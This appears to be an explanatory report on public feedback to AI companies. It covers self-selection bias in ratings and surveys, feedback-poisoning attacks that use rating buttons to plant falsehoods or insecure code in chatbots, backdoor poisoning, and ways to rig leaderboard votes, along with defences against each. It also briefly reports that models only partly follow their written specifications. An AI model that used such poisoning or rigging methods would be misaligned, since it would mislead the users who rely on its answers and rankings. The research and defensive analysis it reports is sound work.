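A company can adopt a rule and still fail to get its model to follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against written rules, using AI models as judges and focusing on cases where a model judged its own answers. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged its own answers, it scored an average of 79% for following the Model Spec. It scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, one of the subjects where the public and the company disagreed.

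OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that successive models have broadly improved at following the Spec, but says that those in use still don't follow it fully. Training can lag behind a change in the text, and a model can misapply a rule in situations its training didn't cover. Checking whether a vote had any effect therefore requires testing the model as well as reading the new rule.

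### Influence without control

Supporters of these exercises can point to results. Ordinary people supplied a constitution that differed substantially from the company's, and a model trained on it behaved differently. OpenAI used its survey to reword rules for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Both companies published their data, so outsiders can count the votes in other ways and see whether they reach the same conclusions.

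Critics can reply that the companies kept control throughout. In June 2023 OpenAI took part in an earlier exercise with 1,000 Americans, but it agreed only "to consider and respond to" the results, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*. OpenAI's position had changed little by March 2026. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final version. Public input is one of several things they consider.

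The critics are right that the companies hold the power, though public advice can still matter. Neither Anthropic's exercise nor OpenAI's survey used a binding count to set the rules for a model that the public uses. Anthropic used a fixed formula to decide which statements went into the constitution, but the resulting model was a research experiment. OpenAI asked about the rules for its real products, but it could accept or reject each proposal.

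A company could go further without putting every safety rule to a vote. It could announce in advance which rules are open to change and how much support a change needs, then publicly explain any refusal, as OpenAI has partly done. Stronger commitments would give organised groups more reason to try to sway the result, so who could take part would matter even more. Both companies recruited participants through a controlled process, which is much harder for a campaign to flood than an open poll.

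## Who gives feedback and who does not

Anthropic and OpenAI recruited people for their exercises on model rules, but most public feedback comes from volunteers and so suffers from self-selection bias. Collecting more ratings reduces random error but does not remove this bias.

### What a million ratings are worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how large an error self-selection causes. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives this formula for the difference between the average opinion of the people who answer and the average opinion of everyone:

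error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

- f is the share of people who answer.
- σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the whole population, a measure of how much people differ. For a yes-or-no question it is at most 0.5, when opinion is evenly split.
- ρ is the correlation between answering and opinion. It is zero if the two are unrelated and positive if people with a high opinion are more likely to answer.

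The formula is exact as long as people report their opinions truthfully.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 1% of them rate it, and ρ is 0.01. The error is then 0.01 × √(0.99/0.01) × σ, or about 0.1σ. A random sample of 100 users has a typical error of σ/√100, which is also 0.1σ. The million ratings therefore estimate the average opinion of all users about as accurately as 100 ratings from randomly chosen users.

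A small, ordinary difference in who gives ratings can distort a chatbot's approval figure. If half of its 100 million users like it, and 1.1% of those users rate it while 0.9% of the others do, the correlation ρ between liking the chatbot and rating it is only about 0.01. The company receives 550,000 thumbs-ups and 450,000 thumbs-downs, so it sees 55% approval when the true figure is 50%. The usual margin of error, which assumes a random sample, would be 0.1 percentage points.

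Ten times as many ratings might not help. If 11% of the satisfied users and 9% of the others rate the chatbot, approval still comes out at 55%, because f and ρ have both risen. The error depends on the ratio between the two response rates, which the company can't work out from the ratings alone because it doesn't know what the users who didn't rate the chatbot think.

Meng used a large survey from before the 2016 US presidential election to estimate ρ, the correlation between whether people report their choice and what that choice is. For Donald Trump, ρ was about −0.005, meaning his supporters were slightly less likely than others to report their choice. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would estimate his support about as accurately as a random sample of about 400.

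Usage logs cover everyone who opens the app, so f is close to 1 and the error almost disappears. But they record behaviour instead of opinions, and they contain nothing recent about people who have stopped using it.

### The vaccination surveys

Researchers can rarely check a survey of opinion against the truth. Vaccination is an exception, because health authorities count the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, Nature, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with official figures on how many had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

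| Survey | Typical number of answers | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of 10 people. The smallest survey, Axios-Ipsos, had 95% confidence intervals that contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. It drew on a panel recruited by post from a list of home addresses, and it supplied tablets and internet access to people who had none. Its accuracy is probably due more to careful recruitment than to its size, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys also missed the official figure.

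The two large surveys were wrong about the trend as well. Their errors grew from a few percentage points in January to 14 and 17 in May, so they overestimated how fast vaccination was spreading. Companies often accept that their ratings are skewed but still trust the month-to-month changes, and this result is a reason to be careful about doing so.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a published reply, objects that Meng's framework doesn't account for errors other than sampling bias and can't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The first point is fair, because Bradley and colleagues calculated ρ from the total error. That includes any error from question wording or from people misreporting their vaccinations, so self-selection may account for only part of the 17 points. They assessed trends by comparing the surveys' slopes directly with the official one, which doesn't depend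 on the framework.

Surveys elsewhere had similar problems. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 German surveys and found a median error of 9.8 points among adults under 60. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a survey in India with about 25,000 responses at a time was off by 37 points on average, while one with about 2,700 was off by 14.

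### Why very good and very bad ratings predominate

In online reviews, five-star ratings are typically the most common, one-star ratings often come second, and few ratings fall in between. An experiment with a music CD suggests that this isn't because people love or hate most products.

Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, asked 66 students to listen to a CD and rate it, and 60 did. More than 90% of them gave it two, three or four stars. On Amazon, more than 60% of the ratings for the same CD were one or five stars. The average rating was 3.12 in the experiment and 3.54 on Amazon.

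Hu and colleagues identify two biases in product reviews. People mostly buy things they expect to like, which raises the average rating, and buyers with strong feelings are more willing to spend time on a review. In their experiment, the students who felt most strongly about a CD said they would be the most willing to review it on Amazon. But the experiment used only one CD, which the students hadn't chosen or paid for, so it can't show how much each bias contributes.

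Hotel data let us examine the second bias separately. *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2021) uses private satisfaction ratings from about 390,000 guests of a large hotel group, including guests who never posted a review. Of the guests whom the hotel didn't invite to post, about 5% had privately rated their stay 4 out of 10 or lower, compared with 10% of those among them who posted anyway. Very satisfied guests also posted more often than those in the middle, though the difference was smaller.

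The direction of the overall bias from self-selection varies, so a company can't correct for it by always subtracting half a star. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (Askalidis and Malthouse, 2016) analysed about 239,000 reviews from four online retailers. Customers who came to the site on their own initiative gave 3.88 stars on average, while buyers who responded to an email gave 4.3. The volunteers' ratings therefore understated how satisfied buyers were, whereas Amazon's reviewers were more positive than the students.

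### Who rates chatbots

Few users press the rating buttons, as Meta found with its hearts. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 programmers who used an internal coding assistant at Google over nine weeks. The programmers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in 2% of conversations.

The programmers expressed feelings much more often in what they typed. A language model classified about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. By contrast, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of sampled thumbs ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude were positive in October 2024, and 73.4% in November. The comparison is rough because the users and products differ, but a company could easily get opposite impressions from the two kinds of feedback. Nam and colleagues suggest that typed feedback is mostly negative because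 people often have to say what was wrong with an answer to get a better one, but gain nothing by praising a good one.

*Who's in Charge?* warns that people who rate Claude are self-selected, but treats changes in their ratings over time as informative. Those changes may be informative if the same kinds of people keep rating, but a rise in approval could also mean that annoyed users have stopped rating or stopped using Claude. At Google, programmers whose messages were more negative in one month were slightly less likely to use the AI assistant in the next (a correlation of 0.15).

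Less is known about who the raters are. In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, most of whom had given feedback. More than three quarters were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. Daily users were more likely to have clicked thumbs up or down, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written comments, but both associations were weak. The respondents came from AI forums, the researchers' social media followers and a paid survey site, so the sample was also self-selected. They were early adopters too, surveyed when about 15% of American adults had tried ChatGPT.

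Of those who had used ChatGPT's thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 53% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. People may exaggerate this, but if some users do rate that often, they will have far more influence than the rest. A user who rates 200 answers a year counts as much as 200 people who each rate one, unless the company limits how many ratings it takes from each person.

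### What the form lets people say

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that ChatGPT's feedback form also narrows what people say. Each user gives feedback on one answer at a time. Users can't see or discuss each other's feedback, and they can't change a rating if they later discover that the answer was wrong. In 2023, a thumbs-down opened a blank text box, but a year later it opened a list of categories.

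The survey fits this argument. Three quarters of respondents had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, but only 29% had written a comment. Those who did mainly wanted to contribute to AI development, describe how well the chatbot worked for a particular use, or report a fault. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Only 11% of commenters had heard back from OpenAI.

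The survey can't show how much of this is due to the form, because all the respondents had used much the same one. The text box allowed ethical objections, and people may care more about whether the chatbot works. OpenAI could test the form's effect by showing different forms to randomly chosen users and comparing what they write.

### Weighting the answers

The most common correction for self-selection is post-stratification. The company divides its users into groups, calculates the average rating in each group, and weights each average by the group's share of all users. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users:

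| | Casual users | Daily users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Like the new version | 50% | 80% | 56% |
| Ratings received | 4,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Thumbs-ups among the ratings | 50% | 80% | 71% |

The raw ratings show 71% approval because daily users are ten times as likely to rate. Post-stratification gives (0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 80%) = 56%, the correct figure. The weighting reduces precision because each casual user's rating counts ten times as much as a daily user's. The 14,000 ratings are only about as precise as 6,100 equally weighted ones.

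This works because the casual users who left ratings were typical of all casual users. Suppose that 0.8% of the casual users who like the new version rate it, but only 0.2% of those who dislike it do, because most of them close the app instead. The company still gets 4,000 ratings from casual users, but 80% are thumbs-ups. Daily users also show 80%, so the weighted result is 80%. The true figure is still 56%, and the company couldn't detect the error from the ratings alone. Weighting can correct the balance between groups, but it can't supply the missing views when a group's silent members differ from those who rate.

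The vaccination surveys had this problem. The Census survey weighted its answers by age, sex, education and race but still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues tried weighting one round of Axios-Ipsos answers by age and gender alone, to approximate the Facebook survey's cruder method. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time, so most of the difference between the two surveys came from who had answered.

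Companies have some information that pollsters lack, such as whether each user came back the following week. They could weight the ratings so that the raters' return rate matches that of all users. That should help with opinions closely connected to returning, such as overall satisfaction, but less with opinions on matters such as whether the chatbot should discuss politics.

### Inviting people at random

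A company can also ask randomly chosen users for a rating instead of relying on a button that anyone can press. If it asks 2,000 people and they all reply, the result will usually be within about 2 percentage points of what it would get from asking every user, however many users the chatbot has.

Many people invited to give feedback won't reply. If 1,600 of 2,000 do and 60% of them approve, then between 48% and 68% of the whole 2,000 approve, whatever the other 400 think. If only 20 reply and 60% of them approve, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.6%. So it is better to get replies from most of a small sample than to send more invitations.

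As a test, the hotel group randomly chose about a quarter of the guests who had completed its private survey and invited them to post their rating publicly. The invitation made everyone more likely to post, but it had the most effect on guests with moderate opinions, so the spread of public ratings came closer to the spread of private ones. Extreme opinions were still too common. The average public rating was no more accurate, because invited and uninvited reviews overstated guests' private ratings by the same amount.

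Even the private ratings came from volunteers. Only about 2% of the guests who received the satisfaction survey filled it in, and Karaman could compare reviewers only with those guests. The experiment is good evidence of how an invitation affects people who already answer surveys, but it provides little evidence about the other 98%.

Prompted reviews also tend to be shorter. At the four retailers, they averaged 160 characters, compared with 300 for unprompted ones. But the emails didn't reduce the number of unprompted reviews, so a shop could use prompted reviews for the average rating and unprompted ones for the details.

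### When a prompt hides bad news

Many companies ask users for feedback after a certain amount of use, which is simpler than choosing users at random but leaves out people who gave up early. Steam, a large online shop for computer games, began asking players for reviews in October 2019, apparently after about three hours of play. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used 21.6 million reviews of 315 games to compare reviews written just before and just after the three-hour mark. Once Steam began asking, there were about four times as many reviews just after the mark as just before it, and the gap between the two groups in the share of positive reviews widened by 6.6 percentage points.

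The extra reviews made scores less responsive. Suppose a game gets 100 unprompted reviews a month, and a bad update cuts the share that are positive from 70% to 50%. If the game also gets 300 prompted reviews a month, 90% of them positive both before and after the update, its score falls only from 85% to 80%, and a label such as "mostly positive" may not change.

Chen and colleagues found this effect on Steam, where they identified downturns by falls in the ratings from players' first two hours. A label with fixed boundaries, based on reviews written just past the three-hour mark, responded to 42% of downturns before the prompt was introduced and 12% afterwards. For reviews written just before the mark, where nobody received a prompt, the figure rose slightly, from 41% to 47%.

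The reviews as a whole still contained about as much information about downturns, because their larger number made up for the weaker reaction of each one. The paper recommends adjusting the labels after introducing a prompt, but a label that reacts to smaller falls will also react to more falls that mean nothing. A chatbot company that starts prompting for ratings would likewise have to reconsider its alarm thresholds.

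### Asking the people who didn't answer

The most direct remedy is to follow up with a random sample of the silent users, which measures their views instead of guessing them. Suppose 600 of 2,000 randomly chosen users reply, and 70% of them approve. The company then picks 200 of the other 1,400 at random and phones them or offers a small payment. If all 200 answer and 50% approve, the estimate for all 2,000 users is (0.3 × 70%) + (0.7 × 50%) = 56%.

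Some of the 200 will refuse. If half do, the company still knows nothing directly about 35% of the people in its original sample. Those who refuse twice may be the least interested or the most annoyed. A phone call can also change the answer, because people are often more polite when talking to a person than when clicking a button. The company can compare how often the late responders and the remaining silent users use the chatbot. If the two groups behave very differently, it shouldn't assume that they think alike.

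A company also has to decide whom to ask. A sample of current users leaves out people who cancelled last month, though the company can usually still email them. It also leaves out people who have never used the chatbot but are affected by it. To hear from this second group, the company has to recruit from the general public, as OpenAI did for its survey on the Model Spec.

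## How a few users can corrupt a model through its rating buttons

Raters who aren't typical of a company's users can mislead it even if they are honest. Dishonest raters can also teach its model a particular falsehood or bad habit, which is called feedback poisoning. For years there seemed to be good reasons not to worry about this. One user's ratings are a tiny fraction of the total. Users can rate answers but can't write them, so they have no obvious way to get a chosen sentence into the training data. And many researchers thought that preference tuning affects a model's tone and manners but not its knowledge.

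### Tay and BlenderBot 3

The best-known early attack on a public chatbot targeted Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, and didn't involve rating buttons. Tay was soon posting offensive messages. Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", PCWorld reported, but didn't explain how it worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to repeat phrases, which it then learned. If so, the attackers supplied Tay's words themselves, which a thumbs-up doesn't allow.

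Meta expected hostile users when it opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to American adults in August 2022. It planned to train later versions on users' conversations and feedback. The technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), acknowledges that this requires learning methods that can withstand bad behaviour. Meta trained in large batches rather than continuously, which gave it a chance to filter the data first.

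Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to separate helpful users from trolls. They simulated users who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. Half labelled every message correctly, and the other half were trolls who mislabelled messages 80% of the time. The researchers then trained a program on 200 of these labelled messages and measured its errors on new ones.

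To find suspicious labels, they divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the labels in the remaining part. They could then remove individual labels that differed from the predictions, remove users whose labels differed too often, or do both.

| Training data | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful users only | 4% |
| Half trolls, no filtering | 31% |
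| Suspicious users removed | 23% |
| Suspicious labels removed | 19% |
| Both removed | 12% |
| All troll data removed, using the true answers | 8% |

Removing both worked best because trolls tend to give wrong labels repeatedly but also give some correct ones. The filter caught 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of what it discarded was good data.

Filtering also failed against what Ju and colleagues call "gaslight" trolls. These users submit only unsafe messages, worded so that the danger is hard to recognise, and label all of them safe. Filtering raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. This may be partly because no helpful user had labelled similar messages correctly, so the model had no correct labels to compare with the false ones.

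Real users caused less trouble than the simulated ones. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 94,000 thumbs ratings from BlenderBot 3's users. About 30% of participants had hostile or toxic conversations, but many of them seem to have rated honestly. In those conversations, paid raters approved of 81% of the answers that users liked, but only 36% of the answers that users marked as off topic.

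A reward model trained on all the users' ratings agreed with paid raters 80.7% of the time. Filtering out suspicious users raised this only to 82.0%, while a model trained on about 23,000 paid labels reached 88.8%. Paid raters also labelled the test answers, which gave the model trained on paid labels an advantage. Even so, trolls were probably a smaller problem for Meta than ordinary disagreement and carelessness.

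### Getting around the limits of a rating button

A troll who flips labels at random makes a model worse in general. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised for the ICLR conference in 2026) investigated whether one user could plant a specific falsehood using only questions and ratings.

The attacker words a question so that the model is about as likely to give a false answer as a true one, then approves the false answers and disapproves of the true ones. If the model almost never gave the false answer, the attacker would rarely get the chance to approve it, and if the model almost always gave it, training could hardly make it more likely. In the KTO formula, an answer that starts at a probability of 50% can raise r by up to ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, while one that starts at 99% can raise it by only 0.01. The attacker's questions must also resemble the ones other people will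 ask, or the training won't change the answers those people get.

This balance was easy to get. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave the false answer 47% and 68% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 43% of the time. Preventing users from writing a model's answers gives little protection if an attacker can lead the model to write the answers they want.

### What the model learned

For the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 rated answers. They poisoned 200 of these and took the other 1,800 from a public research dataset. In one experiment, the attacker wanted the model to treat an invented African animal as real.

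The researchers tested the model before and after training by giving it two statements, one describing the animal and one denying that it existed. The model chose the false description 5% of the time before training and 51% of the time after training on the poisoned ratings, or 65% if the attacker had added the question that other users would ask. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

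They also promoted false financial news, such as a sudden crash in share prices, and a piece of insecure code. The code switches off a check that a program is really connected to the website it meant to contact, which could let an eavesdropper intercept the data. These are the results with 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000:

| What the attacker promoted | Chosen from two options | Appeared in open-ended answers |
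|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 51% or 65% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The last column matters most because people usually ask a chatbot open questions rather than have it choose between two statements. When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or the financial news, the model went back to its original answers. They had to poison 5,000 of 10,000 ratings before the falsehood appeared in 16% of open-ended answers. The poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives lower figures for large amounts of data, 11% for the animal and 8% for the news.

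Tuning can therefore change more than style, though the old view that it changes only style has some basis. It was hard to make the model state, unprompted, a new "fact" that contradicted its earlier training. Changing its coding habits was much easier, probably because it could already write both secure and insecure versions of the program, and the ratings only had to make one more likely. That makes insecure code the most worrying result, since the program still works and a user who can't read code has no reason to complain.

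The training method also matters. Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal experiment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from pairs of answers. They report 11% on the two-option test and 5% in open-ended answers. They call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but the figures are much lower than KTO's 51% and 65%. Still, the results suggest that the problem isn't confined to one training method.

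### Why other people's ratings don't drown out the attack

In the financial news experiment, even when the researchers mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before any poisoning. The effect depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings rather than their share of the total.

A hundred malicious ratings can outweigh 10,000 honest ones on a subject if most of the honest ones are about something else. Suppose a company has a million ratings, and only five come from honest users who asked about some obscure medicine. An attacker who rates 95 answers about it supplies 95% of the feedback on that medicine but less than 0.01% of the total. The gaslight trolls had a similar advantage because honest users had left no examples on their subject.

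Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in a different kind of attack, where malicious documents are slipped into the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The number of malicious documents needed for the attack to work stayed roughly constant, although the largest model trained on more than 40 times as much text as the smallest. Smaller experiments on later stages of training gave a similar result.

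This is good evidence against relying on dilution, but it doesn't show that 100 ratings would be enough to corrupt any chatbot. Souly and colleagues wrote the malicious text themselves, while an attacker with a rating button has to get the model to produce it. They also planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the backdoor. Ordinary users do ask about share prices, so their ratings could counteract what an attacker teaches the model about them.

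### Whether it would work on a commercial chatbot

A company that trains on a million ratings might receive 200 from an attacker, or 0.02%. The smallest share that Hillel and colleagues report for a successful attack is about 1%, which is 50 times higher. If an attack's success depends only on the number of poisoned ratings, the lower share wouldn't hinder the attacker, but nobody has shown that this holds for ratings when the share is so low.

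Using a general research dataset probably made the attack easier, because such a dataset contains few questions about an invented animal or the day's financial news. On a popular subject, a real company would also have ratings from people who knew the right answer and disliked the false one. I expect an attack to be about as easy as the experiments suggest on an obscure question, but much harder on one that thousands of people ask.

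Size is a more doubtful defence. Commercial chatbots are far larger than Zephyr, but Souly and colleagues found that larger models were no better protected, up to 13 billion parameters. A more capable model may still be harder to train into giving false answers. Zephyr chose the false headline a third of the time before it was poisoned, so it wasn't hard to push further. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check that a large model would produce the false answers, and never trained it on them.

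Companies may use ratings to train a reward model instead of training the chatbot on them directly. A poisoned reward model might give a high score to a false claim about an invented animal, but the score has no effect unless the chatbot makes that claim in training. A chatbot may write insecure code without any help from an attacker, however, and the poisoned reward model would then reinforce it. *LLM Hypnosis* didn't test attacks through a reward model.

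Companies also filter their data in ways they don't disclose. Hillel and colleagues say commercial systems may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't evaluate, and they have told major providers about the attack. Their work shows a weakness in the method, but the chance that someone could exploit it in ChatGPT or Claude is unknown.

There is no publicly known case of anyone corrupting a commercial chatbot through its rating buttons. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because companies have little reason to publicise an attack, and a successful one would look like an ordinary mistake. Spammers have tried something similar on email. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes groups that reported huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as "not spam", hoping to retrain its filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early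 2018. The spammers had a financial motive, as would a company that wanted chatbots to recommend its products.

### Limiting and scoring users

The simplest defence is to limit how much any one person can contribute. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples from each user, or giving each additional example less weight. If a user's second rating counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, 200 ratings from one person count for about as much as six at full weight. With a cap of five ratings per person, the attacker would need 40 accounts to supply 200.

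A cap on each user's ratings is easy to implement and doesn't require judging who is honest. It discards information from enthusiastic users, though they are often over-represented anyway. Its main weakness is that people can get around it by opening more accounts.

A company can also score users by how often they agree with trusted ratings. It might ask paid raters to judge a sample of the answers each user has rated, and ignore users who disagree with the raters too often. The filter that Ju and colleagues tested had no trusted ratings and had to learn from the same data it was checking. Trusted ratings should therefore help with gaslight trolls, but checking a useful sample for every user would be expensive.

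Honest users also often disagree with paid raters. In the BlenderBot 3 data, paid raters approved of about half the answers that users had marked as nonsensical, and across all the ratings, the two groups disagreed about 30% of the time. A company that excluded everyone with more than 30% disagreement would lose many sincere users, so suppose it sets the limit at 50%. An attacker could then give 200 false ratings and 800 ordinary ones. If 30% of the ordinary ratings also disagree with the paid raters, the attacker's overall disagreement rate is 44%, which is under the limit.

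A strict limit also removes sincere users whose tastes differ from the paid raters', and hearing from such people was one of the main reasons to collect public feedback. The limit doesn't help when the trusted raters miss the problem. For example, a rater who checks only whether a program runs would approve of the insecure code.

### Unusual questions and tests before release

The questions used in *LLM Hypnosis* look strange, so a company could discard ratings on questions that don't resemble normal use. This would probably stop the paper's exact attack. But attackers can vary their wording, and Hillel and colleagues found that a mixture of wordings worked slightly better than a single one in open-ended answers. A strict filter would also discard feedback on games, fiction and riddles, where odd requests are common.

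Automatic filters have done badly on a related problem. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for abnormal text, and an AI judge of quality, on 5,040 normal and 100 poisoned maths examples of the kind people might contribute for training. Most of the filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. Filters might do better against poisoned ratings, because an attacker who has to coax a false answer out of a chatbot has less freedom to make it look ordinary than one who submits a whole training example.

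If poisoned ratings get through, the company can still catch the damage before release. Bursztein suggests comparing the new model's responses with the old one's on the same requests, and requiring the new model to pass a fixed set of test cases. General tests aren't enough to catch the damage. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers directly into the training data, the model chose the falsehood 97% of the time, but its general knowledge score fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

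Testing works best when the company can guess what an attacker would want. It can ask both versions of the model for thousands of short programs and scan them for known security faults, which should expose a jump like the one in the experiment. It can also compare their answers to questions about vaccines, elections and its competitors' products. It can't write a test for every obscure medicine or invented animal, though a falsehood that almost nobody asks about also does less harm.

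### Defences with a guarantee

Some researchers have tried to prove that a training method will withstand a limited number of false answers. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, presents a defence for online training, in which a system asks people for comparisons while it learns. The system compares each behaviour with a fixed reference behaviour m times. The defence assumes that the attacker can falsify at most C of those answers, and the company has to know C in advance.

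If a share o of the answers favours the behaviour, the system uses a higher figure:

o′ = o + γ(1 − o), where γ = C / (C + m)

Suppose m is 900 and C is 100, so γ is 0.1. A good behaviour that would have won 60% of the comparisons falls to 49% when the attacker flips 100 of them. The adjustment raises it to 54%, which makes the system less likely to drop it. The adjustment also raises every other behaviour and keeps their order the same, so it can't by itself undo an attack that has put a bad behaviour ahead of a good one.

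The guarantee therefore depends on collecting so many answers that the false ones hardly matter. Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent moving around an 11-by-11 grid. With the settings they used, their theorem requires about 1.6 million answers for every one the attacker can falsify, and at least 8 trillion answers for each comparison. A simulation can supply that many, but a typical chatbot response gets at most one rating from people.

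The defended agent chose the best move 97.72% of the time under attack, the same as an undefended agent that was not under attack. The researchers didn't report how an undefended agent performed under the same attack, but it would probably have done just as well, since the attacker changed fewer than one answer in a million. The theorem helps show what a guarantee needs, but it is still far from being a practical defense for a chatbot.

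*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts what the model can learn from users. The company makes a small random change to its model, asks users to vote between the old and new versions, keeps the winner, and repeats the process. Training uses only the result of each vote, not the individual questions, answers or ratings. After ten rounds there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible final models, all built from changes that the company generated. An attacker can influence which of these wins but cannot insert a sentence about an invented animal.

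If there are b rounds with s independent votes in each, and an attacker can change m votes per round, then

chance that the attacker changes the final model ≤ b(2m + 1) / √(2πs)

With ten rounds, a million votes per round and ten false votes in each, the chance is at most 8.4%. With 100 false votes per round, the limit rises to 80%. The formula allows for nearly tied votes, so the real chance would be much lower if one version were clearly better.

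However, the model learns very little from each vote. A million people's votes produce a single choice between two versions, which discards everything they noticed about particular answers. Labiad and colleagues improved models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on maths problems using a few hundred evaluations, but they scored the versions on correct answers instead of asking users to vote. With 300 rounds of a million votes each, the formula allows a 36% chance that a single false vote per round changes the outcome. A company that wanted both steady improvement and a strong guarantee would therefore need far more voters.

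## How votes on model leaderboards can be rigged

In simulations, people can move a chatbot up a public leaderboard without changing the chatbot, by casting a few thousand well-chosen votes, entering extra models, or asking questions that suit one model.

### How an arena works

The best-known leaderboard that ranks models by public votes is Arena, which began at UC Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the names. Arena estimates each model's strength by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, and ranks the models on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

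The top models on the leaderboard are rated so closely that a small error can move one several places. In early 2026, the first-placed model won only 58% of votes against the 20th, according to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026). That is a gap of about 56 rating points, or an average of about 3 per place.

A high leaderboard rank is worth money because customers and investors treat it as evidence of quality. *The Trust Paradox*, a 2026 interview study of eight computer science researchers, found that all of them distrusted leaderboards but still used them to narrow down their choices. The leaderboard company Arena has also become a large business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put its annualised revenue from paid evaluations at $100 million in June, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026)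 reports that investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October.

### How an extra model can reverse the order

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2024 that fitting Bradley-Terry to votes from people with different tastes amounts to a Borda count, in which a model gets one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower. In the simplest case, where every pair of models meets equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks models by their total wins across all voters, which are also their Borda points.

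This means that the order of two models can depend on a third. Suppose two voters prefer A to B and three prefer B to A, so B wins by 3 to 2. Then someone enters C. The two voters rank the models A, C, B, and the three rank them B, A, C:

| | Points from the two voters | Points from the three voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 each | 1 each | 7 |
| B | 0 each | 2 each | 6 |
| C | 1 each | 0 each | 2 |

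A now wins by 7 to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If each voter votes once on every pair, Bradley-Terry estimates that A would win about 58% of votes against B, but A actually won 40%.

A's victory is defensible, since nobody ranks A last and two of the five voters rank B last. But whoever chooses whether to enter C determines the winner.

### Rigging votes between anonymous models

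An attacker who wants to favour a model by voting first has to recognise its answers. Asking "Who are you?" often works, but Arena discards votes on answers that mention a model's name. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) instead put the same questions to 22 models and trained a simple program on the words in their answers. The program cost about $440 to build and, with well-chosen questions, could tell most models from the others more than 95% of the time.

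The researchers then simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model appears. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. But with well over a hundred models on the site, the target appeared in only about one pair in 66, so the attacker had to ask roughly 206,000 questions to cast those votes. Models at the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer votes. The lowest-ranked model tested rose four places with 381 votes and 24,000 questions.

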